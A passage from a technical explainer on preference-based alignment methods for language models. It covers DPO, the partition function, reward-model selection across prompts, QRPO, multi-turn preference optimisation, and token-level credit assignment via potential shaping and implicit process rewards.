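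Someone who uses log-ratios to pick the top three responses from a mixed pool would choose C, E and B, but the three with the highest rewards are E, C and D.

### Selecting training data from many prompts

Developers often score responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones as training data. Benchmarks for reward models usually check only whether a model ranks responses to the same prompt correctly. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) test the selection by scoring a pool of responses, keeping the top 30% and averaging the human ratings of those kept.

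The main pool contains four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping 454 responses at random would give an average rating of 2.83, and choosing them by human rating would give 3.73. Choosing them with each of six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33.

Next, they subtracted a baseline from every score, namely the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This cannot change the ranking within any prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It also fell when Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 did the scoring, by 0.10 and 0.22 points respectively.

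Three of the six reward models were trained on pairwise preferences, and two of those three lost the most. Their training loss doesn't constrain f(x), yet their scores evidently contained useful information about it. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a reward model's values beyond its labelled data are learned rather than observed. These values are probably useful here because a network applies the same weights to every prompt. If it learns to reward accuracy from comparisons within prompts, it will also give higher scores to prompts whose answers are mostly accurate.

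These levels are far from reliable, however. On HelpSteer, differences between prompts account for 45 to 65% of the variation in the reward models' scores but only 26% of the variation in human ratings. Fixed thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer pool kept 46 to 60% of those in HelpSteer2, a later dataset.

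#### Regression and pairwise losses

A loss that compares scores with ratings does constrain the level. If a prompt has n responses with rewards r_j and ratings h_j, let e_j = r_j − h_j be the errors and ē their average. The mean squared error then has two parts:

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + ē²

The term with e_j − ē depends only on differences within the prompt, and ē² measures the error in the prompt's average score. For example, rewards of 1 and 3 for responses with ratings of 2 and 3 give errors of −1 and 0, so each part is 0.25. Adding 5 to both rewards raises ē² to 20.25 but leaves the within-prompt part at 0.25, and it would not change a Bradley-Terry loss.

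Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to isolate the effect of the level. They trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on ratings for 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, with five random seeds per condition. One condition used the full loss, another shuffled the average ratings between prompts, and the last dropped ē² altogether. They then selected 30% of the responses to 1,123 new prompts:

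| Target for each prompt's average | Average rating, 1.7B | Pairs ranked correctly, 1.7B | Average rating, 0.6B | Pairs ranked correctly, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

The models with no target for the average were the most accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt, but they selected worse responses than the models with the correct target. At 1.7 billion parameters, the average rating of the selected responses differed by 0.118 (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). Using a benchmark of within-prompt accuracy to choose between these models would therefore have meant choosing the one that selects worse responses.

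A separate experiment compared the regression losses with a Bradley-Terry loss, training every model on the same 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and testing it on the main HelpSteer pool. At 1.7 billion parameters, the average rating of the selected responses was 3.222 with the full regression loss, 3.162 without the ē² term and 3.042 with Bradley-Terry. The level accounts for only 0.060 of the 0.180-point gap between full regression and Bradley-Terry. The remaining 0.120 must have other causes, because neither Bradley-Terry nor regression without the ē² term uses the level. One may be that regression uses the size of the rating difference, while Bradley-Terry uses only which response won.

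Better selection has not yet led to a better fine-tuned model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained policies with DPO on data filtered with either the original or the baseline-adjusted scores. Both policies won 50 to 51% of comparisons against the starting model. The two AI judges often changed their verdict when the answers swapped places, so this test could easily have missed a real difference.

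### Training on comparisons between prompts

Labelers could also directly compare responses to different prompts. In the graph of compared responses, such a comparison links two otherwise separate pieces. If we know that people prefer D to B with probability 0.6, D's reward must exceed B's by 0.405. Together with the comparisons within each prompt, this difference determines all five rewards up to a single constant. With 10,000 prompts, 9,999 links chosen to connect them all would reduce 10,000 unknown constants to one.

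Comparisons across prompts can also determine the weights of features such as prompt length, which cancel when both responses share a prompt.

The meaning of such a comparison is less clear. A labeler comparing a flawless answer to an easy question with a decent answer to a hard one might judge which is more useful, or which answers its own question better. By the second standard, a labeler might prefer B to D. The instructions to labelers would have to specify the standard, and the right choice depends on what developers want to do with the scores.

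In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) compared reward models trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt with reward models trained on randomly matched pairs from different prompts. They used six language models to generate responses to prompts from two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models simulated the labelers, choosing the winner of each pair with some random errors. They trained the new reward models on 40,000 pairs and used each one to pick the best of 500 responses to a test prompt. The models trained on pairs from different prompts picked better responses.

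The information about f(x) cannot explain this gain, because f(x) has no effect on the choice between 500 responses to the same prompt. A further experiment suggests that the gain comes from greater differences between the paired responses. Sun and colleagues ranked ten responses to each prompt and formed same-prompt pairs either from the two in the middle or from the best and the worst. With the middle pairs, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. With the best and worst responses, the advantage of cross-prompt pairs was smaller. Comparing two nearly identical responses gives a model little evidence about which features matter.

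Sun and colleagues' theoretical analysis, however, gives a reason to limit the contrast within pairs. Its bound on the error in estimated reward differences grows as preference probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the bound is tighter for pairs with fairly similar rewards. The experiments used simulated labelers that already had one score scale for all prompts, so they don't show whether people can compare responses across prompts consistently.

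DPO cannot use cross-prompt pairs without an estimate of each prompt's log Z. A policy that predicts a probability of 0.6 for D over B from its log-ratios alone must get at least one comparison within a prompt wrong. A separate reward model avoids this conflict, and the policy can still benefit if the cross-prompt pairs improve the reward model's ranking within prompts.

### Training on one scored response at a time

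Some tasks come with scores instead of comparisons. A program passes a certain share of its tests, and some reward models give each answer a number. To fit a policy to such scores, we can rearrange the formula for the best policy:

β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

The right side is the reward after the operation P, which subtracts β log Z(x) to give the log-ratio reward. If we knew Z(x), we could use this as a target for each response and minimise the squared difference between it and the policy's log-ratio. For response C, the target would be 1.792 − 0.916 = 0.875.

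The method can use absolute scores even if their overall level is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every reward for a prompt also adds 5 to β log Z(x) and leaves the target unchanged. It does require information about the other responses to the prompt, because they determine Z(x).

*Direct reward optimisation* (DRO), the method in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024), trains a second function V(x) alongside the policy to estimate β log Z(x). (An equation in the paper's appendix prints V with the opposite sign.) If the rewards for all responses to a prompt are accurate, the fit can be perfect only when V(x) equals β log Z(x), because the policy's probabilities must sum to one.

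With only one response per prompt, a sufficiently flexible V can fit every reward without any change to the policy. If the data contain only C for the first prompt, for example, setting V to 1.792 and leaving the policy at the reference fits perfectly, so the policy learns nothing from the score. A network that has to predict V for many prompts cannot copy each reward, but how much of the reward is attributed to V and how much to the policy then depends on how the network generalises. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) also objects that V can be unstable to learn and that V and the policy affect each other's training. Its method estimates Z(x) from scored responses instead.

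**Regressing reward differences.** REBEL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids Z by going back to pairs. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, describe it as minimising

E[ ( difference in log-ratio rewards − difference in rewards )² ]

for two responses to the same prompt. For C and B, the target is 1.099. DPO would record only that C won or lost, whereas REBEL uses the size of the difference. Both cancel Z(x), and with exact rewards for connected pairs, both have the same best policy.

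### Why Z is hard to estimate

The partition function is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference, so one can estimate it by sampling responses. The estimate can be unreliable because a few rare responses with high rewards can dominate the average.

Matrenok and colleagues calculate the noise for rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With n samples per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate of log Z is approximately

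√( (exp(σ²/β²) − 1) / n )

For σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the paper concludes that a usable estimate needs about 10⁴⁰ samples. This figure comes from exp(100), which is actually about 2.7 × 10⁴³, but drawing either number of samples is infeasible.

The formula only holds when n is much larger than exp(σ²/β²). With a realistic number of samples, the main problem is that the estimate is far too low. Here β log Z is exactly 5, but an estimate from ten samples would typically be about 1.3. This is because the responses that contribute most to Z have rewards around 10 standard deviations above the average, and the reference model produces a reward that high about once in 10²³ samples.

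The example is also extreme, and a real reward model is unlikely to follow a normal distribution that far out. For a given n, the size of the noise relative to Z depends only on the ratio σ/β. The noise is about as large as Z when n is roughly 50 for σ/β = 2, and when n is roughly 8,000 for σ/β = 3. Estimating Z by sampling is therefore reasonable when the KL penalty is strong compared with the spread of rewards, but infeasible when it is weak.

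### Quantile reward policy optimization

Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), a method from Matrenok and colleagues, changes the reward so that Z is known in advance and doesn't need to be estimated.

First, they write Z in terms of rewards alone. Responses with the same reward contribute the same factor exp(r/β), so we can group them:

Z(x) = E[ exp(r/β) ]

Here E is the average over the rewards of responses from the reference. Z is the moment-generating function of the reward distribution, evaluated at 1/β, so anyone who knows that distribution can calculate Z without listing the responses.

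Real reward distributions are unknown and differ between prompts, so QRPO replaces each reward with its quantile:

R_q(x, y) = the probability that a response from the reference has a reward no higher than r(x, y)

A response that beats 90% of the reference's responses has a quantile reward of 0.9. If rewards vary continuously, the quantile rewards of the reference's responses are uniform between 0 and 1, since by definition 10% of them lie below 0.1, 20% below 0.2, and so on. The average is then a simple integral:

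Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β( exp(1/β) − 1 )

This is the same for every prompt. The loss for a single response is

( R_q(x, y) − β log Z − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) )²

At β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,026, so Z is about 2,203, log Z is 7.70 and β log Z is 0.77. If the policy starts at the reference, training initially pushes up the probability of responses with a quantile above 0.77 and pushes down the rest. The best policy multiplies the reference's probabilities by these factors:

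| Quantile reward | Regression target | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.77 | 0.0005 |
| 0.45 | −0.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.77 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0.14 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 10 |

The best policy thus gives about 90% of its probability to the reference's top 23% of responses. In one of the datasets, the average quantile is 0.45 for rejected responses and 0.91 for preferred ones. In training with β = 0.1, the preferred responses did become more probable and the rejected ones less probable. With β of 0.01 or lower, the threshold rises to at least 0.95, and both kinds of response became less probable in training. This moves probability to responses outside the data.

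The researchers estimate a response's quantile by generating n responses from the reference model and taking the fraction that score no higher than it does. If the true quantile is q, the standard deviation of this estimate is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is at most 0.5 even with n = 1.

#### A different reward

QRPO makes Z easy to calculate by changing what the policy maximises. In the running example, the quantile rewards of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The gaps are equal, although C's original lead over B was larger than B's lead over A. The best policy for the original rewards multiplies the odds of B against A by 2 and the odds of C against B by 3. Under quantile rewards the two factors are always equal, so no value of β gives the original best policy of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6).

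The new reward depends only on how a response ranks among responses to the same prompt. D's quantile is 0.5 and B's is 0.75, even though D has the higher original reward. Any increasing transformation of the rewards for a prompt leaves the quantiles unchanged, so QRPO does not use the level of the scores, although Matrenok and colleagues present it as a way to learn from absolute rewards. It does need a scoring function that works on single responses.

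Much of the reduction in noise also comes from discarding the size of the differences. For normally distributed rewards with σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the original objective raises the probability only of responses more than 5 standard deviations above the average. QRPO's objective raises the probability of the top 23%, and a handful of samples is enough to tell roughly which responses those are.

We can also change the distribution of the reward by applying a function f to the quantile, and Z then becomes the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1. If f(t) = log t, Z is β/(β + 1), and the best policy is exactly best-of-N sampling with N = 1/β + 1, or best of 11 at β = 0.1. If f is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the reward is normally distributed again and Z = exp(1/(2β²)), but the difficulty with rare responses returns. A response that beats all the sampled references has an estimated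 quantile of 1, which this function turns into an infinite reward.

The formula for Z also fails when many responses have the same score. Suppose 80% of the reference model's programs fail every test and the rest pass them all. A new program that fails every test has a quantile of 0.8, because the definition counts ties. This is above the threshold of 0.77, so training would make the failing program more probable. The correct Z for this distribution gives a threshold of 0.88. Matrenok and colleagues give a separate formula for rewards with only a few possible values, but they treated test pass rates as continuous in their experiments.

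#### Results for chat and code

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL on two language models and two chat datasets. They trained 225 models with each method and used a validation set to choose the best. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, supplied the scores for QRPO and REBEL and the preferences for the other two. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors:

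| Model and data | Before | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 ± 0.4 | 47.7 ± 0.1 | 49.2 ± 0.1 | 46.3 ± 0.1 | 50.6 ± 0.1 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 ± 0.4 | 39.4 ± 0.4 | 47.0 ± 0.2 | 39.5 ± 0.4 | 49.8 ± 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 ± 0.4 | 42.1 ± 0.1 | 44.0 ± 0.1 | 40.7 ± 0.1 | 44.4 ± 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 ± 0.4 | 38.8 ± 0.2 | 38.8 ± 0.2 | 31.5 ± 0.2 | 38.8 ± 0.2 |

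QRPO was clearly ahead with Llama, but with Mistral it was barely ahead on one dataset and tied on the other. Without the length control, DPO did slightly better than QRPO with Mistral on both datasets (49.8% against 46.6%, and 39.0% against 36.7%), though the standard errors are about 1.8 points.

On LeetCode programming problems, the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. The average pass rate was 20.9 ± 0.5% before training. Fine-tuning on correct programs lowered it, and the other four methods raised it:

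| Method | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct programs | 18.8 ± 1.1% |
| SimPO | 22.3 ± 1.4% |
| REBEL | 26.1 ± 1.8% |
| DPO | 30.2 ± 1.4% |
| QRPO | 32.7 ± 1.0% |

Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's lead to information that is lost when scores become preferences. REBEL's results make this doubtful, since REBEL also uses the scores directly but did worse than DPO on LeetCode and no better on most of the chat tests. Moreover, the chosen QRPO models for Magpie-Air used a single reference response per prompt, so the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1, depending on whether a response scored at least as high as the reference response. This estimate is right on average, but each training signal is just the outcome of one comparison.

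The evidence that using scores directly reduces length bias is better. ArmoRM's developers had trained it not to favour long answers. In the best Llama models for Magpie-Air, longer answers tended to have higher log-ratio rewards after DPO and SimPO, but not after QRPO or REBEL. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that turning ArmoRM's scores into preferences brings the bias back.

### Conversations with several turns

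Comparing two conversations can also involve different values of Z, even when both start with the same message. The model's prompt at each turn is the whole history so far, so if the histories differ, each has its own Z.

Suppose a user says hello, the model replies, and the user then sends either the first prompt or the second, with equal probability whatever the model said. Two conversations have the same first reply, but one continues with the first prompt and ends with B, while the other continues with the second and ends with D. The conversation ending with D has a total reward 0.405 higher, but the sum of its log-ratios is 0.470 lower. Applying DPO to whole conversations would again predict that people prefer D with probability 0.385 instead of 0.6, because the log-ratios leave out the difference in reward that comes from the user asking an easier question.

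The Z terms do cancel if the model's reply determines what the user asks. Suppose one reply always leads to the first prompt and another always leads to the second. Both replies have zero reward and a reference probability of 0.5. The best policy takes the later rewards into account, so it gives the two replies weights of 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 and 0.5 × 6 = 3, or probabilities of 0.294 and 0.706. Their log-ratios are −0.531 and 0.345. Adding the log-ratios of B and D gives −0.754 and −0.348, which differ by 0.405, the difference between the rewards of B and D. The Z terms cancel because the whole conversation has a single Z of 4.25, as one long response would.

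Whole-conversation DPO is therefore exact when the model's choices determine everything that happens, but it can fail when a user, a tool or a website adds randomness. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes this form of DPO for multi-step problem solving, with preferences between complete solution attempts. It also notes a different weakness, that a preference between two long attempts does not show which steps caused the success or failure.

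*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) changes the penalty to deal with differing histories. Instead of penalising the policy's departure from the reference in each state, it penalises changes in how often the policy reaches each combination of state and action. Z then normalises a single distribution over all these combinations, so it is the same in every state. Each step still contributes its own log Z, however, and a longer conversation contains more of them. To remove the remainder, the method adjusts for length and weights step t of a conversation with T steps by

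γᵗ · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γᵀ)

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This makes Z cancel, but it also changes the assumption about people, who now choose according to length-adjusted rewards instead of total rewards. The same difficulty arises outside text. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) treats a video as a sequence of frames, finds that Z depends on the earlier frames, and uses value functions to offset it.

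*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) does not assign a reward to each response. It measures a policy by how often people prefer its conversations to those of another policy, and uses that measure to define a value for each action in each state. This splits the problem into a separate optimisation in each state, where all the actions share the same history. The paper proves that its algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat once the KL penalty is included.

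## Rewards for single tokens

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios. These are only one of many ways to divide the same total into rewards for single tokens, because comparisons of complete responses do not determine each token's reward.

### Text generation as a sequence of choices

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe text generation in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state, written h here, is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The action, a, is the next token, and appending it to the text gives the next state, h'. A response ends in a terminal state, after which there are no more rewards. Text only grows, so the model never returns to an earlier state, and only one path leads to each state.

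In the running example, let A consist of the tokens p and q, B of s and t, and C of s and u. The first choice is between p and s. After p the only continuation is q, and after s the model chooses between t and u. With β = 1, the token probabilities are:

| Token | Text before it | Reference | Best policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | prompt | 0.5 | 0.2 | ln 0.4 = −0.916 |
| q | prompt, p | 1 | 1 | 0 |
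| s | prompt | 0.5 | 0.8 | ln 1.6 = 0.470 |
| t | prompt, s | 0.5 | 0.25 | ln 0.5 = −0.693 |
| u | prompt, s | 0.5 | 0.75 | ln 1.5 = 0.405 |

The log-ratios add up to −0.916 for A, −0.223 for B and 0.875 for C, as before.

In standard training with PPO, the reward model scores only complete responses. The last token receives the whole score, and the earlier tokens receive only their share of the KL penalty.

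### Potential shaping

Suppose that each token has a reward r(h, a) and that people choose between responses by total reward, as the Bradley-Terry model describes. Their comparisons determine the totals up to a constant for each prompt, but not how each total divides among the tokens. These three divisions fit the example's comparisons equally well:

| Division | p | q | s | t | u | Totals (A, B, C) |
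|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.792 | 0, 0.693, 1.792 |
| Large reward for s | 0 | 0 | 5 | −4.307 | −3.208 | 0, 0.693, 1.792 |
| Log-ratios | −0.916 | 0 | 0.470 | −0.693 | 0.405 | −0.916, −0.223, 0.875 |

The gap between u and t is 1.099 in every row, because both tokens follow the same text and end the response. The gap between s and p is 0, 5 or 1.386.

Potential shaping turns one division into another. Let the potential, Φ, assign a number to every state, and define

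r'(h, a) = r(h, a) + Φ(h') − Φ(h)

Over a response that passes through the states h₀, h₁, …, h_n, the added terms are

[Φ(h₁) − Φ(h₀)] + [Φ(h₂) − Φ(h₁)] + … + [Φ(h_n) − Φ(h_{n−1})] = Φ(h_n) − Φ(h₀)

This sum telescopes because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Setting Φ to 5 after s and 0 everywhere else turns the first row of the table into the second.

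Shaping preserves people's choices only if the potential at the end, Φ(h_n), is the same for every response to a prompt. It is usually set to zero. The potential at the start, Φ(h₀), is already the same because the responses share the prompt. If Φ were 1 at the end of C and 0 elsewhere, C's total reward would rise by 1, and the probability that C beats B would rise from 0.75 to 0.89.

Without the condition on the last state, any two token reward functions r and r' would be equivalent. Only one path leads to each state, so adding up r' − r along that path, starting from zero, gives a potential that connects r and r'. The definition of equivalent rewards in Rafailov and colleagues omits the condition, but their theorem imposes it by setting the value of every terminal state to zero.

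The same construction shows that shaping accounts for every change to the token rewards that leaves comparisons unchanged. If the totals under r and r' differ only by a constant for the prompt, the potential equals that constant at the end of every response, so the condition holds. With the final potential set to zero, the potential can still take any value at each unfinished text. The example has three such texts: the prompt alone, the prompt with p, and the prompt with s.

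Reward redistribution moves reward from the end of a response to earlier tokens. If each response's total reward stays the same, this is a case of potential shaping and does not change the best policy, because the average reward and the KL penalty depend only on the probabilities of complete responses. It can still change how fast training finds that policy. With all the reward at the end, the reward following a sampled s is 0.693 or 1.792, depending on the next token, while a reward given at s itself does not depend on that token.

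### Log-ratios as advantages

To show which division the log-ratios choose, we need the highest penalised score that a policy can expect from a given state onwards. This is the soft value function:

V(h) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|h) · exp( (r(h, a) + V(h')) / β )

It is zero at terminal states, and we can calculate it by working backwards from them. The best policy in each state has the same form as the formula for complete responses, with the value of the next state added to the token's reward:

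π*(a|h) = π_ref(a|h) · exp( (r(h, a) + V(h') − V(h)) / β )

Taking logarithms gives the main result:

β log( π*(a|h) / π_ref(a|h) ) = r(h, a) + V(h') − V(h)

The right side is potential shaping with the soft value as the potential. In the example, with all the reward at the end, the value after s is ln(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6) = ln 4. The value after p is 0, because q is certain to follow and has zero reward. At the start, the value is ln(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) = ln 2.5, which is log Z.

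| Token | Reward | Value after | Value before | Reward + value after − value before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | ln 2.5 | ln 0.4 |
| q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s | 0 | ln 4 | ln 2.5 | ln 1.6 |
| t | ln 2 | 0 | ln 4 | ln 0.5 |
| u | ln 6 | 0 | ln 4 | ln 1.5 |

The division that gives s a reward of 5 leads to the same log-ratios, because the value after s is then lower by 5.

In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better it is than the value of the state in which the model takes it. The log-ratio is the advantage under the best policy. (The paper's Q-function also includes β log π_ref, so subtracting the value from it strictly gives β log π*. Leaving out the reference term gives the log-ratio.)

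Only this division in the class has the log-ratio form. Each unfinished text has one free potential and one equation, because its next-token probabilities must sum to one. Solving the equations backwards from the finished texts determines each potential in turn, and the solution is the soft value.

Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues states that every class of token rewards contains a log-ratio reward. DPO can therefore learn the best policy for any token rewards, provided that the compared responses start in the same state and end in terminal states. Both conditions come from the sum over a response:

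total reward = total log-ratio + V(h₀) − V(h_n)

If the prompts differ, the two values of V(h₀) generally do not cancel. If a response stops early, V(h_n) is not zero. Suppose all the reward comes at the end. Someone who compared the unfinished texts p and s by the rewards earned so far would be indifferent, but the log-ratios give s a 0.8 probability of winning. That probability is right only for someone who also counts the soft value of what may follow.

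The theorem implies that searching for text with high penalised reward is the same as searching for text that the best policy makes probable. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts in parallel. A DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters summarised 256 Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with human-preferred summaries. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

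### A preference model for every prefix

*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* starts from rewards for prefixes, the initial stretches of a response. Its classes are larger than those of potential shaping. Two prefix rewards belong to the same class if

r'(x, y_≤i) = r(x, y_≤i) + f(x, y_<i)

where y_≤i is the first i tokens and y_<i is the tokens before the i-th. The free term f may depend on the preceding tokens as well as the prompt. All candidates for the next token share the same preceding text, so f does not affect a choice between them.

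But it can affect a choice between complete responses, because no other token's reward offsets it. In the example, adding 1 to the rewards of both t and u raises the totals of B and C but not A. This increases the probability that C beats A from 0.857 to 0.942.

The method also replaces the preference model. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula at each position and multiplies the results, so the sum over tokens moves outside the logarithm:

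L = −E[ Σ_i log σ( log-ratio reward of y_w's i-th token − log-ratio reward of y_l's i-th token ) ]

With the example's log-ratios, C beats A at the first position with probability 0.8 and at the second with probability 0.6, so the model gives C a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and A a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. These don't sum to one because they leave out the cases where each response wins one position. Among the cases where one response wins both positions, C wins 6/7 of the time, as in the ordinary model.

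Real labelers state one preference per pair of responses, but the loss counts it once at every position. People prefer C to A six times in seven, so the loss pulls the reward difference at each position towards ln 6. Added over two positions, these differences would imply odds of 36 to 1 for the complete response, while the labelers' odds are 6 to 1.

The free term does not cancel from this preference model either, because the two responses have different preceding text after the first token where they differ. The paper's appendix removes the term by defining the loss in terms of the normalised reward, whereas in DPO the term cancels because of the assumption about how people choose.

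The paper also argues that its formulation preserves the best policy under the KL penalty, but the proof normalises once over complete responses, while the method normalises at every token. If we put the end-of-response rewards into the method's next-token formula, the policy is (0.5, 0.125, 0.375), which scores 0.693 on the penalised objective, while the best policy scores 0.916. The formula gives p and s equal probability because it does not account for what may follow s. It gives the best policy only if each token's reward already includes the value of what may follow, as the log-ratios do.

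The method still raised accuracy over DPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, for all four models tested. Accuracy rose from 64.4 to 68.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 87.0 to 88.1% for Qwen-3-8B. These runs divided each response into 256 segments. With only two segments, Llama's accuracy was 64.3%, no better than with DPO. Part of the gain may depend on tuning, since the gap for Qwen shrank from 1.1 points at β = 1 to 0.2 at β = 0.5.

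### Log-ratios as process rewards

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which can help find mistakes or guide training. Labels for individual steps are expensive, but a program can often check the final answer. A method called Implicit PRM therefore trains the total log-ratio to predict whether the final answer is correct, then uses the log-ratios of parts of the solution to score its steps. *AgentRM* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that act over several steps, using each step's log-ratio as its reward.

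Implicit PRM uses σ(total log-ratio) as the probability that an answer is correct, so its loss constrains the absolute level of the log-ratio. The trained model's probabilities must sum to 1, which limits that level. If the reference answers a question correctly half the time, training can at most double the total probability of correct answers. The log-ratio of correct answers, averaged under the reference, is then at most β ln 2. When β = 1, a log-ratio of ln 2 gives a predicted probability of only 2/3.

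#### How token credit can arise

DPO never receives a label for a single token. Each update gives every token of the preferred response the same positive weight and every token of the rejected response the same negative weight. If the two responses begin with the same tokens, the contributions of those tokens cancel. A comparison of B with C therefore directly affects t and u but not s. Once the responses differ, one comparison does not show which token mattered, so the model has to learn this from many comparisons.

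Rafailov and colleagues give three examples where this seems to have worked, and they call for larger studies. In one, they took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a $38,000 job offer for an entry-level position and altered it to mention $250,000 and a management position. The trained model's log-ratios changed mainly at the altered tokens and little elsewhere. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a different pair of responses on which DPO's token rewards were imprecise. A few chosen examples cannot show how often either result occurs.

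The ranking of tokens can also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) compared the sizes of token log-ratios at successive checkpoints with those at the end of training. The correlation rose over time, but the overlap between the top 20% of tokens at a checkpoint and the top 20% at the end remained limited.

#### Why a good total is not enough

A model can score complete responses correctly and still assign credit to the wrong tokens. Suppose the data contain only comparisons between A and C. The policies (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) both make C three times as probable as A, so both predict the comparison perfectly. But the log-ratio of token u is 0.405 under the first and −0.405 under the second.

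Even perfect log-ratios may not identify the wrong token. Suppose that p is a harmless opening and q is the error that makes A a bad answer. The reference always follows p with q, so the value falls at p and cannot fall further at q. The log-ratios are −0.916 for p and 0 for q. They correctly show that choosing p leads to a worse result, but someone using them to find the error would pick p instead of q. To find the error, one would have to replace q while keeping p and see whether the answer improves.

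*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in mathematics. In best-of-N selection, the reward model chose among 4, 16 or 64 complete solutions. On ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step of a solution or recognise that there was none. The F1 score for this task is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on incorrect and correct solutions. The paper compared its own method, IPVRM, with log-ratios trained using DPO and Implicit PRM. IPVRM trains the average log-ratio of every prefix to predict the final result.

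| Base model | Best-of-N accuracy: DPO / Implicit PRM / IPVRM | ProcessBench F1: DPO / Implicit PRM / IPVRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 / 25.1 / 28.1 | 27.8 / 25.4 / 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 / 46.7 / 46.8 | 42.4 / 42.2 / 45.6 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 7.7 / 8.4 / 8.6 | 27.5 / 27.9 / 34.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 19.9 / 20.3 / 20.7 | 31.9 / 30.0 / 38.3 |

The methods were almost equally good at choosing solutions, but IPVRM was much better at finding errors, especially with the smaller models. Poor token credit could explain this gap, but so could differences in the test data. The ProcessBench solutions had a different format from the training data, whereas the best-of-N solutions came from the model that had generated the training data.

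Changing how IPVRM weights prefixes during training separates the two abilities more directly. With Qwen3-0.6B, giving later prefixes more weight raised best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 45.2% to 46.5% but lowered the ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 37.2. Giving earlier prefixes more weight lowered accuracy to 43.1% and raised the ProcessBench score to 40.1.

IPVRM's target is also eventual success rather than the correctness of each step. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object to step scores that depend on what happens later, as well as to summed scores, which spread the training signal evenly over all steps. Their method, LCA, predicts whether each prefix contains an error and gives the most suspicious prefixes the most weight. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they report:

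| Method | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| MathShepherd | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| LCA | 40.2 | 55.2 |

MathShepherd labels a step by whether sampled continuations reach the right answer. It chose better solutions than Implicit PRM but was worse at finding errors. Taking the most common final answer gave 50.2%, slightly more than selection by Implicit PRM. LCA's lead on ProcessBench is partly due to tuning, because Jia and colleagues used the benchmark's MATH portion to choose one of LCA's settings. Without that portion, LCA's average is still about 6 points higher than Implicit PRM's, although Implicit PRM did better on the Omni-MATH problems (25.1 against 19.9).

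Gao and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO, adding token rewards to the usual reward for a correct final answer. Token rewards from the DPO-trained model raised average accuracy for two of the four base models and lowered it for the other two, by at most one point. Token rewards from IPVRM raised average accuracy for all four, by 0.1 to 2.8 points.

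## Responses that are missing from the data

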